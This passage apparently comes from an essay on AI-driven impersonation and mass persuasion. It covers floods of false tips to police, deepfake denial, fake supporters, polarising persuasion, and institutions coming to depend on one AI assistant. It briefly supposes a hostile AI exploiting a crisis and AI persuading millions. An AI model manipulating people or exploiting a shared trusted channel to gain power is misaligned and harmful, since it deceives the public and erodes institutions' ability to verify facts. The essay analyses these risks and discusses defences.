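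Impersonation could also damage institutions without giving anyone control of them. Suppose a police force receives 200 genuine tips a month and has time to read 400. If AI systems send another 2,000 false tips that look no different, staff who choose at random will read only about 36 of the genuine ones. The police would miss most of the genuine tips even if they believed none of the false ones. A filter that removed 90% of the false tips and 5% of the genuine ones would solve most of the problem, because staff could then read all the remaining 390.

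False messages also give people an excuse to reject true ones. A minister caught on a real recording can call it a deepfake, and an employee who has learned to distrust urgent calls may ignore a real emergency. Shambaugh argues that hiring, journalism and law all rely on reputations being hard to build and hard to destroy, and on actions being traceable to a person. False identities that are easy to create weaken both conditions. His argument is an opinion formed after he was attacked rather than a measurement, and the other maintainers evidently still trusted his judgment.

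Burtell and Woodside warn that a large number of fake supporters could make an unpopular idea look normal and then help it become popular, because people tend to adopt views that they think others share. They also worry that AI could persuade millions of people directly, faster than political institutions could respond. Mercier's evidence suggests that mass persuasion would be difficult for ideas that contradict what people already believe.

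Some writers on AI risk expect political movements to use persuasion tools on their own members as well as on outsiders. People would become more committed to their existing beliefs, and might judge an argument by whether its author belonged to their side. This could happen without any AI planning to seize power. The change might be gradual and fairly small, but it would make it harder for a country to agree on facts during a crisis, when an ambitious leader or a hostile AI would have the best chance of success.

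General distrust makes an impostor's work harder because fewer people believe a stranger's message. But officials can't verify everything themselves, so they may come to rely on the few sources they still trust. If they all choose the same AI assistant or identity service, it becomes a shared channel like the one in the five-office example. Institutions can prepare by keeping some checks that don't depend on that source, such as paper records, staff who know one another, and someone who can ask in person.
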